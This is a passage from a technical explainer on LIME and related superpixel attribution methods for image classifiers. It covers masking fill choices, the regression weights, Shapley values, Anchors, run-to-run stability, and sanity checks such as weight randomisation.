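Retraining the network on masked images makes masked inputs more like its training data. But retraining takes a lot of compute, and the explanation then describes the retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. The shape of the mask may also still affect predictions. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training had included images with grey patches. It handled missing regions much better, but the mask's shape still seemed to influence its predictions for some classes, including sunglasses.

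Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose correcting the network's outputs without changing the network. They found missingness bias in a vision transformer that classified medical images. When they covered parts of brain scans with black patches, its predictions shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. Jain and colleagues had found that black patches affected vision transformers less than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, though dropping tokens worked better still. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a vision transformer's architecture alone doesn't protect it from the bias.

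Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the classifier predicts each class before and after masking. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies don't change. If a classifier predicts "tumour" for half of the original scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, and "healthy" for the rest, the divergence is about 0.37. Part of such a shift may be legitimate, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer if a patch covers the tumour. But the researchers report that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

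Their correction replaces the list of raw class scores, s, with Ws + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the original. On the brain scans, the correction improved LIME's explanations, as measured by whether the top-ranked features alone preserved the network's confidence. The method needs only the network's raw scores, so it remains model-agnostic.

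This training target is questionable for an explainer. If a mask hides the only evidence for a tumour, the prediction should change, but the correction is trained to restore it. The problem is limited because a single linear formula can't be tailored to each image, but the explanation still describes the corrected network rather than the original one.

### Filling regions with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen instead tried to make the altered copies look like ordinary photographs. They used an inpainter, a network trained to fill gaps in pictures with content that fits the surroundings. Their version of LIME, LIME-G, differs from the original only in the fill image. The inpainter takes the photograph and the mask and fills all the hidden regions together, so the fill for one region depends on which others are hidden.

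To see how grey fill affects LIME's copies, the researchers first made 500 copies of each of 200 photographs. The classifier gave about 20.5% of the 100,000 copies one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. With generated fill, the labels were spread almost evenly. For one photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the grey copies had probabilities near zero whichever regions were hidden, so LIME had little to learn from. The generated copies often kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was missing, and LIME-G consistently highlighted the eye.

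LIME-G improved the deletion score from 0.136 to 0.117 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and from 0.192 to 0.158 on 2,000 photographs of places. On another test, which crops the image to the highlighted area and classifies the crop, the two methods were about equal. The improvement is moderate, and the deletion test has the same weakness as LIME with a plain fill because it also blanks out pixels.

LIME-G's explanations also varied less than LIME's between random sets of masks. *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, a supplement to Agarwal and Nguyen's study, reports that with 50 superpixels, the rank correlation between repeated explanations was 0.573 for LIME and 0.667 for LIME-G. With 150 superpixels, it was 0.155 for LIME and 0.379 for LIME-G. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. LIME was more stable on some images, mostly of birds and medium-sized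 objects.

When the fill is generated, the inpainter can paint back the evidence that the explainer meant to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a hidden dog's snout. With the rest of the dog visible, a snout is the most likely thing to fill the gap. In an example from Lindl and colleagues, the superpixels covering three rose hips missed slivers of the fruit at the edges, and LaMa, a newer inpainter, used these slivers to paint the rose hips back in. When the researchers widened the mask by eight pixels, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. However, the wider mask also hides parts of the neighbouring superpixels, so their effects mix with those of the target region.

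The inpainter can also add evidence where there was none. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in a photograph and had the inpainter fill in the background, it painted feathers and beaks there. LIME hides about half of the superpixels at random, so some of its copies of the image hide the background but leave much of the object visible.

Lindl and colleagues built their own version of LIME around the inpainter LaMa and compared it with plain LIME and LIME-G. They measured realism by the distance between Inception-v3's inner activations on real photographs and on altered copies. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for mean-colour fill and 56.5 for the older inpainter in LIME-G, so generated content is not always more realistic than a flat colour by this measure. On the cropping test, where lower scores are better, their method averaged −1.82 with the mask widened by three pixels, and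 plain LIME averaged −1.63. This difference is small compared with the variation between the 100 test images.

Lindl and colleagues found plain LIME the most stable of the three methods, in contrast to the earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between repeated explanations was 0.889 for plain LIME, 0.852 for the LaMa version and 0.723 for LIME-G. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME-G with grey fill and used 500 copies, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with mean-colour fill, used LIME's default settings and widened the masks for both inpainters. Lindl and colleagues suggest that generated fill is less stable because the content of a region changes from copy to copy. Generated fill is also slower, at about 9 seconds per explanation for LIME-G and 12 for the LaMa version, compared with 4.4 for plain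 LIME.

In the guitar photograph, an inpainter that is given the body and the head of the guitar would probably paint a neck between them. The score for "electric guitar" might hardly change, and the fretboard would get a low attribution even if the network relied on it. So a low attribution from a generative explainer can mean either that the network ignores the region or that the inpainter has restored it, and the user has to look at the altered copies to find out which.

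## Turning the classifier's answers into a score for each superpixel

LIME's regression scores the fretboard using 1,000 pairs of masks and classifier scores. The result is close to the average score of the copies where the fretboard is visible minus the average of the copies where it is hidden. The regression also gives some copies more weight than others and corrects for coincidences, such as the fretboard happening to be visible more often when the body of the guitar is visible too.

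### LIME's weighted regression

The surrogate predicts the classifier's score from the mask:

g(z) = β₀ + β₁·z₁ + … + β_d·z_d.

The intercept, β₀, is the predicted score when every region is hidden. Each β_j, the attribution of superpixel j, is the amount that the surrogate adds when that superpixel is visible. LIME chooses the numbers that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ·(yᵢ − g(zᵢ))² + λ·Σⱼ βⱼ²,

where zᵢ is the mask of copy i, yᵢ is the classifier's score for that copy, and πᵢ is the weight of the copy in the fit. The first term is the usual sum of squared errors. The second is a penalty on large values of β, which makes this a ridge regression. The penalty keeps the scores from becoming extreme when there is little data, at the price of pulling them all towards zero.

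By default λ is 1, and the penalty has little effect. With 1,000 copies of an image divided into 60 regions, it shrinks each score by less than 1%. Garreau and Mardaoui leave the penalty out of their mathematical analysis because there are so many more copies than regions.

The weights πᵢ are supposed to make the explanation local, by giving more influence to copies that resemble the original photograph. The formula is

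π = exp(−D²/(2ν²)),

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. D is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask of all ones, which means one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. Since a mask contains only zeros and ones, this simplifies to D = 1 − √v, where v is the share of superpixels that are visible.

For a copy with half its regions hidden, D is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.293. Its square is about 0.086, and dividing by 2ν² = 0.125 gives 0.686. The weight is therefore exp(−0.686), or about 0.50. The intact photograph has a weight of 1, so this copy counts about half as much.

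| Share of regions hidden | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

Almost all copies of an image with 60 regions have between 22 and 38 hidden, so the weights near the top of the table have almost no effect. Their weights run from 0.72 down to 0.29, which lowers the average number of hidden regions only from 30 to about 29. So although the "L" in LIME stands for "local", the scores describe how the network responds to pictures with roughly half their regions missing, which may be quite different from how it responds when only one is missing.

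The distance also doesn't depend on how large the regions are. If one of the 60 superpixels is a sky that fills 40% of the photograph, a copy that hides only the sky still gets a weight of 0.999, because 59 of the 60 regions are visible. The *image segmentation* documentation for visualime, a LIME package, warns that cosine similarity between masks is a poor measure when segments differ greatly in size, and advises users to compute distances between the images themselves.

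### What the scores settle to

LIME's masks are random, so two runs on the same photograph give somewhat different scores. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores approach fixed values as the number of masked copies grows, provided the classifier's output is bounded and the ridge penalty is omitted. This lets them study the fixed values instead of the noisy scores.

The number of copies the theorem requires grows with d⁷·exp(4/ν²), which is about 10⁴⁰ for d = 60 regions and the default bandwidth ν, so the theorem does not show that 1,000 copies are enough. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the scores can settle with far fewer copies. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on an image of a handwritten digit with eight regions, 1,000 copies gave scores close to the predicted limits.

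The exact formula for the limit is complicated, but it becomes simple when the bandwidth is very large and all copies have the same weight. The score of superpixel j is then

β_j = 2·(E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f]).

E[f] is the classifier's average score over all random masks, and E[f | z_j = 1] is its average over the masks that leave region j visible. Suppose the score for "electric guitar" averages 0.24 over all copies and 0.30 over those that show the fretboard. The fretboard's attribution is then 2·(0.30 − 0.24) = 0.12. Since each region is hidden in half the copies, the average over copies without the fretboard is 0.18, and the attribution equals the difference between 0.30 and 0.18. In the wide-bandwidth limit, LIME's regression therefore reduces to the subtraction at the start of this section.

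The bandwidth can still matter. In slides for a 2022 talk, Garreau and Mardaoui plotted the score of one superpixel in an ImageNet photograph as ν went from 0 to 1, and the score changed sign. Its magnitude never exceeded about a hundredth, but the sign determines whether the region counts for or against the label, so the explanation depended on a setting that few users think about.

The limit scores are also additive. If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, the score LIME gives each superpixel is the sum of its scores for the two functions. This holds at every bandwidth, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the penalty, and makes it possible to work out how LIME scores simple combinations of parts.

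### Linear classifiers and cancellation inside a region

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If w_u is the weight for pixel u, x_u its value and r_u the fill, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the score of superpixel j is

β_j = Σ w_u·(x_u − r_u),

where the sum runs over the pixels in the region. The bandwidth does not appear in the formula. Hiding the region changes the classifier's output by exactly this amount, whatever else is hidden, so the score is as good as a single number for the region can be.

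Even so, a region's score can hide what the classifier does. For example, if the pixels in the left half of a region add 3 to the output compared with a fixed grey fill, and the pixels in the right half subtract 3, the region's score is 3 − 3 = 0 and LIME leaves it out of the display. If the segmentation algorithm instead draws a boundary down the middle, the left piece gets +3 and the right piece gets −3, and they may become the most important regions in the picture, even though the classifier and the photograph have not changed. The score of zero correctly describes what happens when grey replaces both halves together, but a user who reads it as "the classifier ignores this area" is wrong.

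If a region is split in two and the fill is fixed, the scores of the two pieces add up to the score of the original region. This isn't true of LIME's default fill, the mean colour of each superpixel, because splitting a region also changes its fill. If every region is a single pixel, the fill is the pixel's own colour, so hiding it changes nothing and every score is zero.

A similar thing happens with large regions if the classifier gives all the pixels in a region the same weight. Replacing the pixels with their mean leaves their sum unchanged, so the output stays the same. With its default settings, LIME would give every superpixel a score of zero for a classifier that measured only a photograph's total brightness, although that classifier uses every pixel.

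### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's proximity weights are a matter of judgement, and different weights would give different scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives a choice from stated requirements using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Applied to superpixels, the rule works as follows. The explainer begins with a completely masked image and reveals the regions one at a time in a random order. Each time, it records how much the classifier's score changes. The Shapley value of region j is the average change at the moment when j appears, over all possible orders. In symbols,

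φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ]·[ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of regions that does not include j. |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the classifier's score when only those regions are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before j.

Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that have the same form as LIME's surrogate, a constant plus one number for each visible region. They prove that only Shapley values meet three requirements:

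- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the classifier's actual output for the original image.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets a score of zero. This has no consequence for superpixels, since all of them are present in the original photograph.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other regions, its score must not fall.

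LIME's default choices generally violate local accuracy, consistency or both. But the proof assumes a fixed way of hiding features, so each combination of segmentation and fill has its own set of Shapley values. The proof gives no reason to prefer one segmentation to another.

The formula for 60 regions involves 2^60 masks, so nobody can evaluate it directly. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's, but without the penalty and with different weights. A mask that shows k of d regions has the weight

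π = (d − 1) / (C(d,k)·k·(d − k)),

where C(d,k) is the number of masks of that size. For the fully visible and the fully hidden image the weight is infinite, which in practice forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both.

These weights favor very different masks than LIME's weights do. With 60 regions, the masks that hide exactly one region have a combined weight of 1, as do the masks that show exactly one, while those that hide exactly 30 have a combined weight of only 0.066. KernelSHAP therefore relies heavily on almost complete or almost empty copies of the image, which LIME practically never makes.

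In tests on decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer queries than earlier sampling methods to estimate Shapley values accurately. Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in small puzzles. In one, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together they earned $5 based on the highest score. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' answers agreed with Shapley values much better than with LIME or a third method. Participants knew the rule that produced the output, so the test measures more than whether an explanation looks convincing. But how people prefer to divide credit among three men is weak evidence about how to divide it among 60 patches of a photograph.

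In a test on handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee had both methods score single pixels instead of superpixels, with 50,000 queries each. For photographs, users normally score regions. The library described in DEEL's *Kernel Shap* builds KernelSHAP on its version of LIME and uses quickshift regions by default. According to the page, the choice of regions strongly affects the quality of the explanation.

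### A detector that needs several regions at once

LIME and KernelSHAP can give very different scores when a network responds to a combination of regions. Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector makes it possible to calculate both. Suppose the image contains the shape, which spans p superpixels, and hidden superpixels are filled with black. The detector outputs 1 if all p superpixels are visible and 0 otherwise.

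In the wide-bandwidth limit, LIME's score for one of these regions is the average output when it is visible minus the average output when it is hidden. The second average is 0, because the detector never fires without the region. When the region is visible, the detector fires only if the other p − 1 regions are visible too. Each is visible with probability 1/2, so the average output is 1/2^(p−1). Each of the p regions therefore gets this score, and all other regions get 0. The ICML 2021 version of Garreau and Mardaoui's paper gives this result, but the text of the preprint gives 1/2^p. That cannot be right, because a single region containing the whole shape would then get 0.5, and the same text correctly gives it 1.

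To compute the Shapley value, the explainer reveals the regions in a random order. The output stays at 0 until the last of the p regions appears, then jumps to 1. Each of the p regions is equally likely to be last, so each gets a score of 1/p.

| Regions that contain part of the shape | LIME score of each | Sum of LIME scores | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
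| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The limit is a good approximation for LIME's default settings here. For a shape in two of 60 regions, the exact formula gives about 0.51 at ν = 0.25, compared with 0.5 in the limit.

Every row of the table uses the same detector and photograph but a different segmentation. As the pieces get smaller, LIME's scores fall so fast that their sum also shrinks, and an area that completely determines the output looks unimportant. With ten pieces, the detector would fire in only about one of the 1,000 copies, and LIME's score of 0.002 would be indistinguishable from noise. Shapley values always add up to 1 for this detector, but each piece's share still depends on the number of pieces.

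Garreau and Mardaoui point out that LIME halves the score even if only a tiny part of the shape falls into a second superpixel. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1 and its neighbour gets 0. If the boundary moves so that a single pixel of the shape lands in the neighbour, both get 0.5. The explanation would then highlight a large patch of background as strongly as the object.

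Dividing the image into different superpixels can also change which region ranks first. Suppose a network's output is the output of the shape detector plus 0.1 whenever a certain patch of grass is visible. If one superpixel contains the whole shape, it scores 1 and the grass scores 0.1. If six superpixels each contain part of the shape, LIME gives each of them 0.031 and ranks the grass first, even though hiding any one of the six would lower the output by 1, ten times as much as hiding the grass. Shapley values still rank the six pieces first, at 0.167 each, but with twelve pieces each would get 0.083 and the grass would rank first.

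LIME's scores are still correct as averages. They measure how much a piece of the shape matters in copies where half the image is missing, and in most of those copies the shape is already incomplete. But users tend to read a score as the importance of a part of the picture, and the score depends on how finely the segmentation algorithm divided that part.

### Two different rules with the same scores

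A linear surrogate can also give identical scores to networks that work in different ways. For example, if an image has two regions, one classifier might output 1 only if both are visible, while another outputs 1 if either is visible. When all four possible masks have equal weight, the surrogate gives the regions the same scores for both classifiers.

| Region 1 | Region 2 | Both needed: output | Surrogate | Either suffices: output | Surrogate |
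|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| visible | hidden | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| hidden | visible | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| visible | visible | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

For the classifier that needs both regions, the average output is 0.5 when region 1 is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so its score is 0.5. For the classifier that needs only one, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the score is again 0.5. By symmetry, region 2 also has a score of 0.5 in both cases.

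The two surrogates also fit their classifiers equally well. Every prediction in the table is off by 0.25, so the squared errors for each classifier add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The squared deviations of each classifier's outputs from their average add up to 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3, for both. The surrogates differ only in their intercepts, −0.25 for one and 0.25 for the other, which LIME's highlighted picture does not show.

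Hiding region 1 in the original image nevertheless affects the two classifiers differently. The first classifier's output drops from 1 to 0, while the second's stays at 1. A doctor therefore cannot use the scores to find out whether a diagnosis depends on one particular spot in a scan.

Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases either. The second region to appear gets all the credit when both are needed, and the first gets it when either suffices. Each region comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so all the values are again 0.5. The Shapley explanation satisfies local accuracy, since 0.5 + 0.5 equals the actual output of 1, whereas LIME's surrogates predict 0.75 for the intact image when both regions are needed and 1.25 when either suffices.

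The surrogate fails because it sums separate contributions and has no term for a combination of regions. Adding a term for z₁·z₂ would let it fit both classifiers perfectly, with a coefficient of +1 for the first and −1 for the second. But 60 regions form 1,770 pairs, more than the 1,000 copies that LIME makes by default, and a list of pairs is much harder to display than a list of regions.

Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, produces a rule instead of scores. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a condition that is locally sufficient for the prediction. For images, the condition is that a particular set of superpixels stays visible. The classifier should then almost always predict the same label, whatever happens to the other superpixels. The documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes the method, gives 95% as an example of the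 required confidence. Alibi hides the other superpixels with either their average colour or pixels from another picture.

This does separate the two classifiers. When both regions are needed, the anchor has to include both, because the output falls to 0 if either is hidden. When either suffices, each region is an anchor on its own. Anchors also handles the shape detector better. If the segmentation algorithm cuts the shape into ten pieces, the anchor is the set of all ten, and none is left out on account of how many there are.

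An anchor that contains only region 1 may lead a user to conclude that region 2 is irrelevant, even though region 2 would also have been enough by itself. An anchor does not show which of its regions matters most. Because it concerns the predicted label, it also does not reflect a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 if the label stays the same. Finally, it relies on the same ready-made superpixels as LIME. According to Alibi's documentation, meaningful superpixels are crucial for an interpretable result.

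### Agreement with integrated gradients

Real networks are neither linear nor simple detectors, so the formulas above don't directly give LIME's scores for them. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well the linear formula works for real networks by applying it to a linear approximation of each network and comparing the resulting scores with LIME's.

The approximation uses gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's output changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. Calculating them requires access to the network's internals, so this comparison method is not model-agnostic. The gradient at the original photograph alone can be misleading, because the output of a very confident network may hardly react to small changes. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore averaged the gradients at 20 points along a straight path between the photograph and its fill image, in which every superpixel has its mean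 colour. They multiplied each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its fill, then added up the products in each superpixel. This is the linear formula with the average gradient in place of the fixed weight. The products for single pixels are called integrated gradients, an established explanation method.

For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three pretrained networks, they listed the five highest-scoring regions under each method and compared the lists. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no regions in common.

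| Network | Layers | Jaccard index of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 |
| Inception V3 | 159 | 0.35 |
| Random choice from 60 regions | | 0.05 |

An index of 0.43 corresponds to three shared regions out of five, and 0.35 to a little more than two and a half. This overlap is far above chance, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that the regions on which the methods disagree are often close to each other in the picture. However, the scores themselves had quite different numerical values. On small images from another dataset, the index was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer and 0.81, 0.75 and 0.71 for three increasingly deep networks, so the agreement seems to weaken as networks become more complex.

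The overlap suggests that part of what LIME finds with 1,000 queries is a smooth, roughly additive response to the pixels, which 20 gradient calculations can also capture. It doesn't independently confirm that the highlighted regions are the right ones, because both methods used the same superpixels and the same fill, and an error from either would affect both methods. The connection between LIME and integrated gradients also depends on the classifier being smooth. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, has a gradient of zero, so its integrated gradients would be zero everywhere even if LIME found large effects.

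### How much the scores vary between runs

If the classifier's output were exactly a sum of one contribution per region, any sufficiently varied set of random masks would give the same scores, apart from a small effect of the ridge penalty. Repeated runs differ because the surrogate doesn't fit perfectly and its errors depend on which masks are sampled. Explanations are therefore both less accurate and less stable for networks that respond to combinations of regions.

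If all copies have equal weight, random masking gives each score a typical error of about 2s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors and n is the number of copies. If s is 0.1 and n is 1,000, the typical error is about 0.006. Two regions with true scores of 0.025 and 0.020 would then appear in the wrong order in more than a quarter of runs. Four times as many copies would halve the error. Fixing the random seed, which determines the sequence of masks, makes the explanation repeatable because LIME uses the same masks each time, but it doesn't reduce the error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should consider this uncertainty when deciding whether to trust an explanation.

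Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured the variation on 100 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 100 classes. They explained the predictions of the ResNet-18 network with ten random seeds per photograph and kept the quickshift regions fixed, so any differences came from the masks. With a bandwidth of 0.25 and more than 2,000 copies, the lists of the top 20 regions had an average Jaccard index of only about 0.4, which means two runs shared roughly eleven of their 20 regions. Two random lists would share six or seven if the images had 60 regions.

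Tan and colleagues attribute the noise in LIME's scores to its proximity weights. In their analysis, a copy of the image with one region hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with 10 of 20 regions hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the penalty in the regression far outweighs the squared errors and shrinks all the scores towards zero, leaving mostly noise. The surrogate's R² was also close to zero.

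This account doesn't fit the weight of 0.50 calculated earlier, because Tan and colleagues replaced the software's default cosine distance with Euclidean distance, which for a mask is the square root of the number of hidden regions. LIME's inventors recommended Euclidean distance for images, according to SLDS LMU's textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*. But cosine distance between masks never exceeds 1, while Euclidean distance between a mask with 30 hidden regions and the original is about 5.5, so a bandwidth of 0.25 is wide for cosine distance and extremely narrow for Euclidean distance. The version of LIME in DEEL's library uses Euclidean distance with a bandwidth of 45, and according to its documentation, an unsuitable value brings all the weights close to 0. The result of 0.4 is good evidence that a mismatched distance and bandwidth can ruin an explanation, but it probably exaggerates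 the instability of LIME's default settings.

Tan and colleagues also measured a variant, GLIME-Binomial, whose results are a better guide to LIME's defaults. It gives every copy the same weight and instead changes the probability that a region is visible. That probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth. At σ = 5 it is 0.51, so whether a region is visible is almost a fair coin toss, which is close to what LIME does by default. The Jaccard index of the top 20 regions was then 0.493 with 128 copies and 0.661 with 1,024, which is about as many copies as LIME normally makes. An index of 0.661 means that two runs shared about 16 of their top 20 regions.

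At σ = 0.25, GLIME-Binomial had an almost perfect index of 0.998 with 1,024 copies, much higher than LIME's, but the formula suggests that this was because it hid no regions. The probability that any particular region is hidden is then about one in nine million. In 1,024 copies of an image with 60 regions, the explainer makes about 61,000 such choices, so it would most likely hide nothing. The classifier would receive the intact photograph every time, and the explanation would be the same in every run because it contained no information about the regions.

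## Why highlighted superpixels look interpretable

LIME's regression gives every superpixel a score, but users rarely read the full list. They usually look at a copy of the photograph that shows or outlines only the five superpixels with the highest positive scores. This picture is much easier to take in than 60 numbers, but it looks sensible partly for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

### From a list of scores to a picture

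Suppose the six highest scores for "electric guitar" are 0.110, 0.060, 0.032, 0.031, 0.030 and 0.029, and another region scores −0.090. The display shows the first five regions and makes them look equally important, although the top score is almost four times the fifth. It omits the region at −0.090, which has the second-largest effect in the photograph, because its score is negative. Ribeiro and colleagues reasonably chose to highlight only positive regions because these suggest why the network might predict the class, but a user who wants to know why the score for "electric guitar" is only 0.32 also needs the negative ones.

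Chance mostly decides which region ranks fifth and which ranks sixth. If each score has a typical random error of 0.006, as in the earlier example with 1,000 copies, these two would swap places in about 45% of runs. The user would see one highlighted and the other greyed out, with no sign that they were nearly tied.

Any list of at least five positive scores has a top five, even if the highest score is only 0.002. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses a stricter rule, showing at most three regions, and only those whose scores exceed the average by more than 1.5 standard deviations. This can leave a picture with a single highlighted region, but the threshold is still relative to the other scores. The paper's images had about 21 regions on average. If all 21 scores were normally distributed noise, one or two would typically pass the threshold.

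In *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, Wei, Chang and colleagues colour every superpixel, with red for regions that support the label, blue for regions that count against it, and stronger colour for larger effects. In their picture of a macaw, the long tail is red and the body is blue. They call this counter-intuitive at first glance, then suggest that the body is less distinctive than the tail. But a region that is merely less distinctive should score about zero. A negative score means that the network became more confident in "macaw" when the body's colours were replaced, which their suggestion doesn't explain. Colouring every superpixel at least lets a reader notice this problem.

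The highlighted picture also does not show how well the surrogate fits or how stable the explanation is, and a user would need to know both. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the explainer can estimate the fit from the altered copies and report it to the user. On the scanned documents that Telnoff and colleagues studied, the surrogate's R² with quickshift regions was 0.389, so it did not account for 61% of the variation in the network's outputs. The rank correlation between repeated explanations was 0.432. With SLIC regions, the fit was worse but the rankings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.792.

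### Outlines that come from the photograph

The segmentation algorithm draws the edges of the regions, and the classifier's outputs determine only which regions are highlighted. A highlighted region's neat edge can therefore make it look as if the network has recognised the guitar or the ear, even if it hasn't.

A simple control is to highlight regions at random. Suppose 24 of 60 superpixels lie on the object and the display shows five regions drawn at random, without asking the classifier anything. The probability that all five miss the object is

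C(36,5) / C(60,5) = 376,992 / 5,461,512 ≈ 0.069,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k regions from n. At least one region therefore falls on the object with a probability of about 93%, and at least two do with a probability of about 67%. Their edges follow real contours just as closely as those in a LIME explanation, because they are the same edges.

A user who sees one highlighted patch on the object has therefore learned almost nothing about the explainer. Even if a good explainer always put at least one patch there, seeing one would multiply the odds that the explainer is good rather than random by only 1/0.93, or about 1.07. Seeing all five patches on the object is much stronger evidence, since random choice produces that only about 0.8% of the time. A single patch on the object is also stronger evidence when the object is small. If only 6 of the 60 regions lie on the object,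 five random highlights include at least one of them 42% of the time.

Ruling out random choice doesn't show that the explanation depends on the classifier. A program that found the most prominent object in a photograph and highlighted five regions on it would do very well by this standard, whatever network it was meant to explain.

People are also good at finding reasons for what they see. If the fretboard is highlighted, the user may conclude that the network confused the two guitars because of their necks. If the body is highlighted, the user can point to its shape, and if the dog's paw is highlighted, the user can point to the way the dog holds the instrument. Nearly every region of a photograph contains something a person can name, so the user could find a reason for most random selections too.

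Wei and colleagues judged their method partly by how sensible its pictures looked. They replaced superpixels with colours drawn either at random or from the photograph's own range. For a photograph of a vulture, the random colours led to an explanation that highlighted most of the sky, which they described as counter-intuitive. They took the more intuitive picture as support for drawing colours from the photograph. That method may be better, but a network trained on photographs of vultures could well have learned to use the sky, and we can't tell from how the picture looks whether it did.

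### Randomising the network's weights

A more direct check is to damage the network and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way, which score every pixel, usually from the network's gradients. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until none of the original weights remained. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially as the weights are replaced.

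The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same even when the network had lost everything it had learned. They still looked like reasonable explanations because they showed the bird's outlines in the photograph.

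With integrated gradients, the method that Garreau and Mardaoui compared with LIME, the ranking of pixels by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird was still recognisable in the picture after several more blocks of layers were randomised, because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline. On a handwritten digit with a black background and a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is, so the shape of the digit remains visible.

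Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Some saliency methods still highlighted the strokes of the digits, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for legitimate explanations. The researchers also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, and found them strikingly similar. They concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge whether an explanation depends on the model, and that some saliency methods may in effect be doing edge detection or segmentation.

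LIME segments the image in an explicit step, so its explanations will still show patches with tidy outlines if someone randomises all of Inception's weights and keeps the same regions. However, the scores should change, and different regions should rank highest, because LIME calculates the scores from the network's outputs. A randomisation check on LIME therefore has to compare the scores or the selected regions rather than how tidy the pictures look.

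Knab and colleagues ran a version of this check on LIME itself. When they randomised parameters of EfficientNetB4, another image classifier, the resulting explanations led to different predictions for between 67 and 74 of 100 images, depending on the segmentation. This suggests that LIME's choice of regions depends on the network, although the check measures changes in predictions and doesn't compare the highlighted regions directly.

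Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of a new type of vision transformer changed its explanation maps considerably, and takes this as evidence that the maps highlight the regions the model really uses. The result doesn't establish that, because the test only rules out explanations that ignore the weights. An explanation that depends on the weights in a misleading way can still pass.

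### Agreement with what people mark

Another common check is to compare the highlighted area with the area people have marked as relevant. Schallner and colleagues did this for a ResNet50 network that looks for malaria parasites in images of blood cells and was 96.4% accurate on test images. They selected 100 test images of infected cells, each with only one visible sign of infection, and kept the 85 that the network had classified correctly. For each image, they ran LIME with different segmentation algorithms and compared only the highest-scoring superpixel with the area marked by hand. The table shows the average Jaccard index of the two areas.

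| Segmentation | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

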